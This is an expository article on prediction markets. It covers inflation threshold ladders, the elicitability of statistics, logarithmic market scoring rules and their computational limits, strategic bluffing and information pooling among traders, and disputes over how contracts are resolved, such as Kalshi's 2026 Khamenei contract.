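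To get a mean, we have to decide what "2.6% or less" and "3.1% or more" stand for. If we count them as exactly 2.6% and 3.1%, the mean is 2.835%. There is a shortcut, because the figure gains a tenth of a point for every threshold it passes:

2.6 + 0.1 × (0.92 + 0.75 + 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.05) = 2.835.

The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 0.13 percentage points. It depends heavily on the value assigned to "3.1% or more". If inflation were always 3.5% in the cases where it exceeds 3.0%, the mean would rise by only 0.02 points, but the standard deviation would rise to 0.19.

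Prices on a ladder must fall as the threshold rises. Suppose someone offers to sell "above 2.9%" for 18 cents while someone else bids 21 cents for "above 3.0%". A trader can buy the first contract for 18 cents and take the other side of the second for 79 cents, spending 97 cents. The trader collects 1 dollar on the second position if inflation is 2.9% or less, 1 dollar on the first if it is above 3.0%, and 1 dollar on each if it is exactly 3.0%. The trader therefore makes at least 3 cents, and such trades push the two prices back into order.

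Published prices can still look out of order even when traders have nothing to exploit, because the last trade in one contract may be much older than in another. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) faced this problem in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* with the extreme thresholds, which few people trade. They started at the most likely outcome and worked outward, so that a stale price at the edge could not distort the middle. They also used last traded prices, because the midpoint between bid and ask, which usually works for a single contract, caused problems for extreme outcomes, where spreads were sometimes very wide.

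### Which statistics can be elicited

A sponsor who wants only the spread may want to pay a forecaster for that one number instead of using the ladder. Paying for a single number works for the mean and the median. If the payment is a fixed sum minus (x − r)², where x is the published figure and r is the report, the forecaster does best by reporting the mean. If the penalty is |x − r| instead, the forecaster does best by reporting the median.

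A statistic is elicitable if some formula, using only the report and the outcome, makes its true value the only best report. No such formula exists for the variance, the square of the standard deviation, because the variance fails a condition that Kent Osband stated in his 1985 doctoral thesis. If two probability distributions have the same value of an elicitable statistic, every mixture of them must have that value too.

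To see why, suppose that r is the best report for a forecaster who believes distribution P, and also for one who believes distribution Q. A third forecaster gives each event the average of its probabilities under P and Q. Her expected payment from any report is the average of what the other two would expect from it, so r is also best for her.

Suppose one forecaster is certain that the outcome will be 0, another is certain that it will be 1, and a third thinks the two are equally likely. The first two forecasters' distributions have a variance of 0, and the third's has a variance of 1/4. Any formula that leads the first two to report their variances truthfully would lead the third to report 0 as well. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) shows that this problem arises whenever the possible beliefs include two distributions with the same variance but different means,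 together with a mixture of them.

The sponsor can get around this by asking for two means, the mean of x and the mean of x². Both are elicitable, and the variance equals the mean of x² minus the square of the mean of x. In the coin-flip case both means are 1/2, so the variance is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. A market can do the same with one contract that pays in proportion to x and another that pays in proportion to x².

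For inflation, the second contract works better if it pays in proportion to the squared distance from a fixed reference point. In the ladder above, the mean of x² is 8.053 and the square of the mean is 8.037, so overestimating the first number by 1% would multiply the estimated variance by six. If the contract pays in proportion to (x − 2.8)², its mean is 0.0173, and we subtract only 0.035² = 0.0012. A 1% error in that mean changes the estimated variance by only about 1%.

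Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced a measure for this in 2008. The elicitation complexity of a statistic is the smallest number of elicited values needed to calculate it. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) confirms that the variance needs two. The definition has to limit which values count, because otherwise a sponsor could ask for one number whose infinite digits encode the entire distribution, and every statistic would have a complexity of one.

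Osband's condition is necessary but not always sufficient. The mode, or most likely value, satisfies it, since a mixture of two distributions with the same mode keeps that mode. Yet Heinrich proved in 2014 that the mode is not elicitable for quantities that vary continuously. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) shows that it cannot even be calculated from a finite list of reasonably well-behaved elicited values. This matters less for official statistics. An inflation figure with one decimal place has only a few dozen plausible values, so a sponsor can elicit the most likely one by paying 1 dollar for an exactly correct guess and nothing otherwise.

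Seeing the outcome twice would also help. According to *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017), two independent draws from the same distribution make the variance elicitable, because half their squared difference equals the variance on average. That could work for an experiment that is run twice, but not for November's inflation, which has only one outcome.

### Markets in economic statistics

Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank opened the first large market of this kind in October 2002. *Macroeconomic Derivatives* (Gürkaynak and Wolfers, 2007) covers roughly its first two and a half years, with 153 data releases and 2,235 threshold contracts. The releases reported payrolls, retail sales, business confidence and new claims for unemployment benefits.

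The banks used auctions, usually about an hour long, instead of a continuous order book. Each auction pooled the traders' money and paid it out to the holders of winning contracts, as racetracks do. Someone who bought "retail sales up 0.4% to 0.5%" didn't need a seller of that contract, because they could trade against buyers of all the other ranges. This made it much easier to fill orders on 10 to 20 thresholds at once.

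On May 12, 2005, for example, the auction prices implied a mean forecast of 0.72% for April's growth in retail sales excluding cars, while the average forecast in a survey was 0.5%. Reported growth was 1.07%, and the prices had implied about a 22% chance of a figure at least that high.

For someone who only wants a mean, the survey was nearly as good as the market. Over all 153 releases, the market's average error was about 5% smaller than the survey's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The auctions also had newer information, since they typically took place on the morning of the release, while the survey could be a week old. But when Gürkaynak and Wolfers used both forecasts together to predict the outcome, the survey added nothing useful to the market's forecast.

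The market's advantage was that its prices also gave the rest of the distribution. The table compares the average standard deviation implied by prices with the standard deviation of the market's errors.

| Release | Implied by prices | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Payrolls (thousands of jobs) | 96.1 | 100.7 |
| Business confidence (index points) | 2.01 | 1.40 |
| Retail sales excluding cars (percentage points) | 0.44 | 0.42 |
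| New unemployment claims (thousands) | 12.5 | 15.1 |

The spread of outcomes implied by prices was about right for payrolls and retail sales, too wide for business confidence and somewhat too narrow for unemployment claims. Economists had often estimated uncertainty from how much forecasters disagreed, because they had nothing better. Gürkaynak and Wolfers found that disagreement was a poor substitute. Thirty forecasters can all answer 2.8% while each thinks that 2.5% or 3.1% is quite possible. It is less clear whether prices reflected differences in uncertainty from one release to the next. The market's errors were not noticeably larger when prices implied a wider spread, but there were too few releases to rule out a link.

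The individual contracts were well calibrated. Gürkaynak and Wolfers sorted them into 20 groups by price, and the share that paid out did not differ significantly from the price in any group. They also estimated that the risk premium was small. Even for payrolls, the most important release, a typical surprise moved the stock market by only 0.37%, so traders had little reason to pay extra for insurance. If traders were five times as risk-averse as those with logarithmic utility, a payroll contract worth 2.5 cents would have cost about 2.6 cents.

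Diercks and colleagues repeated much of this exercise for Kalshi, with data from 2022 on. They compared Kalshi's forecasts on the day of each release with Bloomberg's consensus of economists. The table gives the average size of the error in percentage points.

| | Bloomberg consensus | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Inflation excluding food and energy | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
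| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 |

Only the median's advantage in the top row is statistically significant, and only at the weak 10% level. Kalshi's median forecast of the Federal Reserve's interest rate was right just before every meeting, but its advantage over interest-rate futures comes largely from one meeting. In September 2024, investors were split between a quarter-point and a half-point cut, and Kalshi's traders leaned toward the half point, which was correct. I read these numbers as showing that Kalshi forecasts as well as the professionals, and possibly better on headline inflation.

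To test the whole distribution, Diercks and colleagues checked where each published figure fell within it. If the distributions are right, about a tenth of the figures should land in each tenth of the distribution. The distributions for interest rates and for inflation excluding food and energy passed this test. For headline inflation and unemployment, low figures came up slightly too often, and the statistical tests were borderline. Traders paying a small premium for contracts that pay out in bad times would produce this pattern.

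### The cost of finer intervals

Few people trade the extreme thresholds, so a sponsor who cares about them may have to run an automated market maker. One LMSR can cover all six outcomes in the inflation table. With b = 100, the sponsor can lose at most 100 ln 6, or about 179 dollars. With five separate LMSRs, one for each threshold, the sponsor could lose about 347 dollars, and the prices could also get out of order from one threshold to the next.

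The bound keeps growing as the intervals get finer. Hanson points out that an operator can add thresholds while the market is open, but that each addition can raise the sponsor's expected cost because it can make the final forecast more informative.

Later designs limit the sponsor's loss by putting less money into finer distinctions. Suppose one LMSR takes bets on which half of the range the figure will fall in. Each half has its own LMSR for bets on which quarter, with all bets refunded if the figure falls in the other half. Further levels divide the range in the same way. Only one market at each level pays out, so the sponsor loses at most b ln 2 per level. If b is 100 throughout, ten levels can cost 693 dollars, the same as a single LMSR with 1,024 intervals. But if b starts at 100 and halves at each level, the total stays below 200 ln 2 = 139 dollars, however many levels there are. The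 drawback is that tiny bets move the price a long way at the finest levels, because the sponsor puts in so little money there. At the tenth level, it can lose at most 14 cents.

Hanson suggests another way to limit the number of contracts, by using fewer thresholds and letting the payments vary gradually between them. Suppose contracts are centered on 2.0%, 2.5%, 3.0% and 3.5%. Each pays 1 dollar if inflation hits its center exactly, and the payment falls linearly to zero at the neighboring centers. If inflation is 2.9%, the 3.0% contract pays 80 cents and the 2.5% contract pays 20. The average of the centers, weighted by these payments, is 0.8 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 2.9. Four contracts therefore give the exact mean for any forecast between 2.0% and 3.5%, and each still works roughly as a bet that inflation will be near its center.

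### Betting on one event given another

Separate ladders for inflation and economic growth don't show how the two are related. Suppose prices imply a 30% chance of high inflation and a 40% chance of weak growth. The chance of both could be anything from 0% to 30%. When Diercks and colleagues looked at the risk of stagflation, the combination of high inflation and weak growth, they could therefore track only the two parts separately.

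A single market maker can cover the combinations. Let A be high inflation and B low growth, and suppose the market starts by treating them as independent. A trader thinks that high inflation would have a 60% chance if growth were low, but has no opinion about growth itself. The trader can buy contracts on "A and B" and pay for them by selling contracts on B. If growth isn't low, all of these contracts are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses. With an LMSR and b = 100, moving the probability of A given B from 30% to 60% has these effects:

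| Outcome | Probability before | Probability after | Trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| High inflation, low growth | 12% | 24% | 69.3 |
| No high inflation, low growth | 28% | 16% | −56.0 |
| High inflation, no low growth | 18% | 18% | 0 |
| Neither | 42% | 42% | 0 |

The probability of low growth is still 40%. The probability of high inflation has risen from 30% to 42%, because inflation is now more likely in one case and unchanged in the other. Hanson proved that only the logarithmic rule always keeps the probability of B unchanged when someone bets on A given B. With a quadratic market maker, the same bet would have raised the probability of low growth to about 41%, although the trader knew nothing about growth.

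The logarithmic rule also keeps the bet from changing certain other forecasts. If the market covers a third event C, such as a change of government, the bet doesn't affect the probability of C given that growth isn't low, given low growth and high inflation, or given low growth without high inflation. People who know about different subjects can therefore work on the same joint forecast without constantly undoing one another's corrections.

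Prices for combinations of events are hard to compute, but the subsidy is modest. Thirty yes-or-no events have more than a billion combinations, yet with b = 100 the sponsor can lose at most 30 × 69.3 = 2,079 dollars, the same as for thirty separate markets.

### Why exact prices are hard to compute

The LMSR sets each price by adding up a term for every possible outcome. This is slow with a billion outcomes, and with 800 yes-or-no questions the number of outcomes has 241 digits. Some sums of that size can be computed quickly with shortcuts, but Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) proved in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* that a general shortcut is very unlikely to exist for several natural kinds of bets.

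Their result concerns a class of counting problems called #P. Each involves counting the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, such as coloring a map with three colors so that no neighbors match. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in #P. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

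A market maker's prices can be used to count the combinations of events that satisfy a set of statements. For example, two events, A and B, have four possible combinations, and we want to count those that satisfy both "A or B" and "not A, or B". Suppose traders have bought b ln 4 contracts on each statement. In the LMSR formula, each statement that a combination satisfies multiplies that combination's term by 4. The two combinations in which B happens satisfy both statements, so their terms are 16 each. The other two satisfy one statement each, so their terms are 4 each. The four terms sum to 40, and dividing by 16 and rounding down gives 2, the correct count.

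With N events, the purchase for each statement is b ln 2^N. The terms for combinations that fail at least one statement are then so small that their total adds less than 1 to the count. Anyone who could calculate exact LMSR prices quickly could use them to work out the sum, and so quickly count the solutions to any list of such statements. That counting problem was already known to be #P-hard, even though each statement involves only two events.

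Chen and colleagues proved that it is also #P-hard to price bets on rankings, whether the bet is that a horse will finish in a given position or that one horse will beat another. An exchange that only matches traders with each other can handle bets on finishing position quickly, so the difficulty with those bets comes from having to quote a price for every bet. But an LMSR can quickly price bets on how far each team will get in a knockout tournament, because the bracket fixes which teams can meet in each round.

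### What approximations give up

One response is to estimate the prices, for instance by sampling random outcomes. Hanson warns that this can let traders profit repeatedly at the sponsor's expense. If the estimates are too high in some recognizable situation, a trader can keep selling at the estimated price and buying the same position through other contracts whose prices are exact. The limit on the sponsor's loss holds only for the exact formula.

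For bets on finishing positions, Chen and colleagues found an approximation that still limits the market maker's loss. The program stores only a table with a row for each horse and a column for each position. When someone buys contracts on a horse in a position, the program raises that entry, then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1. Ten horses need 100 numbers instead of one for each of 3.6 million possible orders. With b = 100, the maximum loss rises from 1,510 dollars under the exact LMSR to 2,303, and this higher limit holds only if the program splits purchases into very small pieces. The table also can't price a bet that one horse will beat another, since many different forecasts of the full order lead to the same table.

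A market can also keep its prices exact and restrict which bets users can make. *SciCast* (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015) describes a science and technology market with more than 10,000 users and about 800 questions, which ran mainly on points. The market stored its forecasts in overlapping clusters of related questions. Users could bet on one question conditional on the outcome of another only if both were in the same cluster.

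Such a market also has to calculate how much each user could lose. Suppose a user moves the probability of B from 50% to 80% if A happens, and from 50% to 20% if it doesn't. With b = 100, each bet could lose 91.6 points. Only one of the bets can count, because A either happens or doesn't, so setting aside 91.6 points is enough, though a simple program would add the two losses and set aside 183. Finding the maximum loss over hundreds of linked bets is another large calculation. One of SciCast's methods approximated it when a user's bets overlapped too much, and erred on the side of setting aside too many points. That could block a bet the user was able to cover, but it prevented bets whose losses the user couldn't cover.

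## When traders hide what they know, and when prices pool it

Market prices can reflect only what traders reveal, whatever bets the market accepts. Under a market scoring rule, a trader who trades only once does best by being honest, but one who plans to trade again may do better by withholding information at first, or by misleading other traders and profiting from their mistakes.

Two traders and three moves are enough to show this. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. Each has privately seen the toss of a different fair coin, and the claim is that both coins landed heads. An LMSR with b = 100 starts at 25%, and both traders know the setup.

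If Alice is honest on her first move, she raises the price to 50% when she has heads and lowers it to 0% when she has tails. She expects to earn 14.4 dollars with heads and 28.8 with tails, or 21.6 on average. Bob can tell from the price whether she has heads or tails, so he moves the price to the correct answer. He earns 34.7 dollars on average and leaves Alice nothing to correct.

If Alice stays silent on her first move, Bob knows only his own coin and averages 21.6 dollars. Alice then knows both coins and averages 34.7 dollars.

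Alice could also bluff. Suppose she has tails but raises the price to 50%, and Bob expects her to be honest. If Bob has heads, he feels certain the claim is true and keeps buying until his money runs out. Alice knows the claim is false and can sell at close to $1. Honesty therefore can't be an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

A sensible Bob would allow for bluffs. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues solved this game in *Gaming Prediction Markets* (2010) for an Alice who must either be honest or act as if she had heads. With fair coins, she bluffs one-third of the time when she has tails. If Bob has heads and sees a price of 50%, he therefore moves it only to 75%. A bluff costs Alice 40.5 dollars on her first move and gives her an even chance of making 138.6 dollars on her second, by correcting the price from 75% to 0%. Her average net profit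 from bluffing is 28.8 dollars, the same as she would make by being honest.

| Alice's first move | Alice's average profit | Bob's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 21.6 | 34.7 |
| Sometimes bluffs with tails | 28.8 | 27.5 |
| Always silent | 34.7 | 21.6 |

The two profits add up to 56.2 dollars in every row because the final price is always correct, so Alice can gain only at Bob's expense. Bob earns least when she tells him nothing, since any hint about her coin makes his knowledge of his own coin more valuable.

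Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013), in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, worked out a response for Bob that makes silence Alice's best choice. In the coin example, if he has heads and sees a price of r, he moves it to 3r/(1 + 2r). If Alice first moves the price to some r between 0 and 1, her expected total is then

28.8 + 50 ln[(1 − r)(1 + 2r)] dollars,

whichever coin she has. This is highest at r = 0.25, where she leaves the price alone.

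### When waiting pays

Traders can sometimes earn more by trading immediately than by waiting. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and Alice and Bob each run a separate test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. With b = 100 and a starting price of 50%, an honest first trader expects to earn 19.3 dollars and the second expects 12.6, so Alice should trade at once.

The test results are independent given the outcome, although before the outcome is known, each result makes a matching one more likely. The coins are independent at first but become dependent once the outcome is known, because if the claim is false and Alice has heads, Bob must have tails.

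Chen and colleagues proved that immediate honest trading is an equilibrium under the LMSR when the traders' private pieces of information, or signals, are independent given the outcome. It is the only equilibrium if every signal changes its owner's belief and no two signals lead to the same belief. In their example, each customer sees whether a product breaks in its first month, which happens 1% of the time with good materials and 10% with poor ones. If the claim is about the materials, customers should trade immediately.

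When signals are independent without that condition, immediate honesty is not an equilibrium if anyone trades more than once. An election may be an example, if each voter knows only their own vote and the votes are independent. Gao and colleagues showed that every equilibrium involves delay. Suppose three traders have their last chances to trade at noon, 1 p.m. and 2 p.m. In equilibrium, the second reveals nothing before noon, and the third reveals nothing before 1 p.m.

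This result assumes a finite number of moves in an order everyone knows, and that each signal matters whatever the others are. The coin example doesn't meet the second condition, because Alice's coin is irrelevant if Bob has tails, but silence is still an equilibrium there. Many real signals fit neither kind of independence, and Gao and colleagues found that some of those cases also have an honest equilibrium.

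### Substitutes and complements

Chen and Waggoner (2017) gave a more general account in *Informational Substitutes*. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once the other is known, and complements if each is worth more. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when they are close together, and you need both to know whether they are.

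A signal's value in a market is the amount it adds to an honest forecaster's expected score. Bob's coin is worth 21.6 dollars on its own and 34.7 dollars once Alice's is known, so the coins are complements. Each test result is worth 19.3 dollars on its own and 12.6 dollars once the other is known, so the tests are substitutes. For the logarithmic rule, *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) derives the results for both kinds of independence by comparing how much information one signal gives about the outcome with and without the other.

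The full definition has to allow for hints, because Alice can reveal part of what she knows. Let V(A) be the expected score of an honest forecaster who has seen signal A. The signals A and B are strong substitutes if

V(A′ and B) − V(A′) ≥ V(A and B) − V(A)

for every A′ that is a blurred version of A, including versions with random noise added, and if the same holds with A and B exchanged. For strong complements, the inequality is reversed.

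Comparing only whole signals can give the wrong answer. Suppose Alice and Bob both know one fact, and each knows half of a two-part clue. If the shared fact matters more than the clue, their whole signals look like substitutes. But Alice would like to trade on the shared fact immediately and keep her half of the clue to herself.

Chen and Waggoner proved that if the signals are strict strong substitutes, then in every equilibrium each trader reveals everything before the next newcomer can trade. If they are strict strong complements, everyone waits as long as possible. Both results require that traders can work out one another's signals from honest trades. Conversely, if the signals are not strong substitutes, some order of trading has no equilibrium in which everyone trades honestly right away.

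These results hold for any strictly proper scoring rule, not just the logarithmic one. The choice of rule can affect whether signals are substitutes, but Chen and Waggoner showed that for some signals, no such rule makes every trader reveal their information right away.

Another remedy is to shrink the gains and losses from later trades. Chen and colleagues studied a version that multiplies them by a factor such as 0.9 in one round, 0.81 in the next, and so on. This may not stop all bluffing, but they proved that when two traders with independent signals take turns, the expected gap between the price and their pooled forecast shrinks exponentially with the number of trades, as long as the signals keep some value on their own. For a claim about inflation, the drawback is that the best information may arrive just before the figure is released, when the market pays least for it.

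Gao and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Jian and Sami in which people behaved much as the theory predicts when the trading order was fixed and known. Most real markets have no such order, and a trader who waits may find that someone else has already used the same information. But if the closing time is known, traders with complementary information can still hold back until it approaches.

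### A price that never moves

Delay does limited harm if the price is right by the close. However, it may never get there, even when nobody is hiding anything.

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a random bit, 0 or 1 with equal chances, and the claim is that their bits differ. If they compared bits, they would know the answer. But whichever bit Alice has, Bob's is equally likely to match it or differ, so she gives the claim a 50% chance. The same goes for Bob. The price starts at 50% and stays there, because neither expects to gain from a trade. Bob learns nothing from Alice's inaction, since she would have done the same with the other bit.

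Alice could reveal her bit to Bob by raising the price to 51% whenever it is 1. With b = 100, this would cost her only 2 cents on average. But Bob would then know the answer and make about 69 dollars by moving the price to 0% or 100%, leaving nothing for her.

No proper scoring rule makes these bits substitutes. Either bit alone is worth nothing under any rule because it never changes the forecast, but knowing both settles the claim.

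Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan (2012), in *Designing Informative Securities*, describe a more realistic case with the same structure. The claim is that a certain candidate will win the presidency. A local activist knows whether the candidate will win the Iowa caucus, but not whether the national result will match the Iowa result. An analyst in Washington knows whether the two results will match, but not who will win Iowa. If all four combinations of these facts are equally likely, each values the contract at 50 cents, whatever they know.

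### Separable contracts

Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, identified "separable" contracts as the ones that avoid this problem. A contract is non-separable if, for some starting probabilities, all traders would agree on its value whatever each had seen, even though their pooled information would sometimes give a different value. Otherwise, it is separable. The condition covers all possible starting probabilities because trading changes what everyone believes, and prices could stop moving before they reflect the pooled information.

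The contract on differing bits is non-separable, but the contract on two heads is separable because anyone with tails values it at zero. The traders can agree on a positive price only if tails are impossible, and then the claim is certain. If they agree on zero, two heads must be impossible.

Ostrovsky showed that a contract is separable if it pays in exactly one possible state of the world, or if its payment is the sum of the traders' signals. When each voter knows their own vote, a contract that pays if most voters choose a candidate is also separable, but one that pays if the candidate's number of votes is odd is not, because it is the differing-bits claim with more people.

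His theorem concerns a finite number of risk-neutral traders who start from the same probabilities and can trade infinitely often before a fixed closing time. If the contract is separable, the price converges in every equilibrium to the value given by their pooled information. If it is non-separable, then for some starting probabilities there is an equilibrium in which the price does not converge to that value. The theorem covers both market scoring rules and a standard model of financial markets in which some people trade at random.

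Under a market scoring rule, equilibrium prices must settle down because no trader can predict on average which way they will move next. If the contract is separable and prices settled on the wrong value, some trader would disagree with that value and could expect a fixed profit from correcting it, however late it was. But the sponsor's total loss is limited, so the profits left to earn must shrink toward zero as the close approaches. Prices for a separable contract therefore can't settle on the wrong value.

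The theorem allows traders to bluff and delay for any length of time. Chen and colleagues' earlier work implies that when signals are independent and every signal matters, no equilibrium reveals everything after a finite number of trades. The price can keep getting closer to the pooled forecast without reaching it.

### Adding contracts

A second contract can fix the differing-bits market. If the sponsor also lists "Alice's bit is 1", Alice can profit by moving its price to 0% or 100%. Bob then knows both bits and can correct the original contract's price. The two contracts are separable as a pair, so Ostrovsky's result, which Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan extended to several contracts, applies. With b = 100 for each, the sponsor pays 138.6 dollars instead of 69.3 for a full answer. A sponsor may therefore have to pay for an extra contract on a fact it has no interest in, such as the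 Iowa result in the presidential example.

A single, unusual contract could also reveal both bits. Suppose it pays 30 cents if Alice's bit is 1, plus 60 cents if Bob's bit is 1. It is separable because its payoff is the sum of a payment for each bit. Each possible final price (0, 30, 60 or 90 cents) corresponds to exactly one combination of bits.

To design either repair, the sponsor must know what kinds of information the traders hold. A guarantee that works without this knowledge can require a huge number of contracts. The three researchers proved that such a guarantee needs at least N − 1 contracts, where N is the number of possible states in which the claim is true or the number in which it is false, whichever is smaller. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, so a claim that is true in half of them needs at least 511 contracts.

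Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, found that only two kinds of single contract are separable whatever the traders know. One pays one amount in a single state and a different amount in all the others. The other pays its highest amount in one state, its lowest in another and something in between in the rest.

Letting traders buy more information helps, but not with every contract. Galanis and Mikhalishchev proved that if a contract pays a different amount in every state, the market always pools traders' information once research is cheap enough. There is no such guarantee for an ordinary yes-or-no contract on a claim that is true in at least two states and false in at least two, however cheap research becomes. Suppose the two bits differ only 1% of the time, with everything else symmetrical. Both traders then give the claim a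 1% probability, and with b = 100 the answer is worth 5.60 dollars, so nobody pays 10 dollars to find it. If finding it costs 1 dollar, the market can still get stuck at a price of 0.1%, where the answer is worth 79 cents. In this example, cheaper research limits the problem to claims whose answer looks almost certain.

### Can traders read the price?

Ostrovsky's theorem also assumes that traders know what kinds of information the others might have and can draw the right conclusions from every price. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, doubt that this assumption holds for complex scientific questions.

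Their main example works for a dated claim too. Suppose an official report due in June will name the cause of a plane crash, and the claim is that it will name pilot error. Traders start by giving pilot error a probability of one-third, with the rest spread over many mechanical faults. Alice has ruled out half of the mechanical faults, so she believes the claim at 50%. Bob has ruled out the other half and also believes it at 50%. Their pooled evidence rules out every mechanical fault, so the claim is certain.

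Bob can work out from Alice's trade how much she has ruled out, but not which faults. He leaves the price at 50% if he assumes her evidence is the same as his, and moves it to 100% if he assumes the two don't overlap. Osipov and Osipov calculated that if both traders consider every degree of overlap equally likely, they end up at about 69%. All three calculations are correct and differ only in the assumption about the other trader's evidence.

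People also make mistakes when the structure is clear. Osipov and Osipov cite an experiment in which participants traded on the order in which three genes activate one another. They knew what kinds of clues the others might have, but prices failed to pool the information in half the cases. When the clues were public, the final price was right every time.

Prices can also fail to pool information when traders don't have exact probabilities in mind and judge each bet by the least favorable one they find plausible. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed that this can happen even with separable contracts, and that the market maker's starting price can affect how much information is pooled. They observed both effects in an experiment.

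### Traders who work together

Osipov and Osipov propose a chat alongside the market, where traders can post their evidence. In the crash example, a list of the faults Alice has ruled out would settle what her trade leaves unclear.

Private communication can also help the sponsor. If Alice and Bob compare their bits and agree to split the profit, they can move the price straight to the right answer and share 69.3 dollars. A group that includes every trader is paid only for the change from the first forecast to the last, so it does best by ending with an honest forecast. Forecasters who are paid separately could instead profit by reporting a false consensus.

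A group that leaves out some traders is more troublesome. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carla trade once each, in that order. If they act separately, each does best by trading honestly. But if Alice and Carla secretly share information and profits, they can play the three-move game against Bob, with Carla making Alice's second move. One person with two accounts can do the same.

A sponsor could avoid public trading altogether. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Conitzer, 2009) places prediction markets within mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to reveal what they know. A sponsor who knows how every possible signal bears on the claim can ask all the traders for their signals privately, compute one forecast, and pay each trader the amount by which their signal improved the forecast's score. Each trader then does best by being honest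 if the others are, and nobody sees an earlier report that could mislead them.

For the differing bits, this scheme finds the answer but costs 138.6 dollars, because adding either bit to the other moves the forecast from 50% to certainty. If Alice and Bob instead hold the same information, neither improves on the other's report, so neither is paid. They can get around this by agreeing that Bob will claim to know nothing, so that Alice collects the full value of the information and gives him half.

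## Resolving the claim, and traders who can change the outcome

Someone has to rule on whether a claim was true, and a contract pays on that ruling. Suppose a trader thinks a claim is 90% likely to be true, and expects a ruling of Yes 95% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. A Yes contract is then worth

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865,

or 86.5 cents. The price estimates the ruling, so it can differ from the probability of the claim even when traders know that probability exactly.

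### Who makes the ruling

The simplest way to resolve a claim is to name a data source, as Kalshi's inflation contract does. Even then, the source may publish more than one answer. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a Kalshi contract on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. Its terms relied on the first major news source to publish a number. The New York Times published a figure within minutes of the ceremony and a higher figure the next day, and Kalshi based its payouts on the first. The inflation contract avoids this problem because revisions don't count under its terms.

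Many claims have no such source. On Kalshi, a staff member decides whether events meet the written terms. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question usually decides, so traders are also betting on that person's judgment and honesty.

Polymarket leaves most rulings to owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Someone proposes a result and puts up a deposit, and the result stands if nobody challenges it within a set period. A dispute can go to a vote among UMA owners, in which the losing side forfeits tokens to the winning side, so each voter has a reason to vote with the majority. Voters usually expect each other to choose the true answer. They also have a reason to protect the system's reputation, since UMA would lose value if traders stopped trusting the system. But a voter who expects the majority to choose a wrong answer gains tokens by choosing it too.

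*Mantic Monday* describes a vote that went wrong. In March 2025, holders of Yes contracts on a minerals agreement between the United States and Ukraine pushed for a ruling when Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting. An employee recommended No two minutes before the vote closed, which was too late for voters to switch. Polymarket then changed its recommendation to match the likely result, and Yes won with 99% of the vote.

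Most disputes are about what the wording of a claim means. In June 2026, a Polymarket contract on a peace deal with Iran, with $345 million at stake, stalled because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). More careful drafting helps, but nobody can list every possible event in advance.

How hard a claim is to settle also seems to affect whether exchanges list it. Adegbenro (2026), in *What Prediction Markets Can See*, scored contracts on African and Latin American topics from 0 to 4 for how easily an outsider could settle them. Sports averaged 3.99, elections 3.98, and security and conflict 0.67. Between January 2022 and November 2025, the exchanges listed 292 contracts on the Africa Cup of Nations and four directly on the civil war in Sudan. In a separate test on 131 political events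 and conflicts, those that were easier to settle were more likely to get a contract, but the result fell just short of the standard Adegbenro had set in advance.

### One question under two sets of rules

In January 2026, Kalshi listed a contract titled "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" US law restricts markets that let people profit from a death. According to InGame, the contract's terms said that if Khamenei left office solely because he died, it would pay its last traded price before the death instead of $1. Kalshi nevertheless advertised the price on social media as a 68% chance that Khamenei would be out of power, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Kalshi declines payouts on Iran leadership prediction market after Khamenei’s death*.

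US and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on Saturday, February 28. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) spoke to a business executive who had bet $3,460 on Khamenei's departure. The Kalshi app put green check marks next to the executive's two bets, indicating a payout of more than $63,000. Minutes later, Kalshi froze the market, on which traders had bet $54 million.

The exchange then issued several clarifications, which InGame describes as conflicting. The newsletter article *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets* reproduces Kalshi's final decision. Contracts would pay the last price before the first strike, at 1:14 a.m. Eastern time. Kalshi would refund the difference to anyone who had bought later at a higher price, and would refund everyone's fees. It lost 2.2 million dollars. On March 2 it filed an amendment with its regulator that added the treatment of deaths to its general rulebook.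 On March 5 customers filed a class action, arguing that Kalshi had invoked the clause only after the death, according to CP24 (2026). Kalshi replied that its rules had been clear from the beginning. The clause was in the terms, but the title and the advertising gave buyers little reason to look for it.

Polymarket ran a similar contract that covered any way in which Khamenei "otherwise loses his position", but traders disputed the timeline of the attack. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reported on March 3 that more than $115 million had been wagered and that some traders were still waiting for their money.

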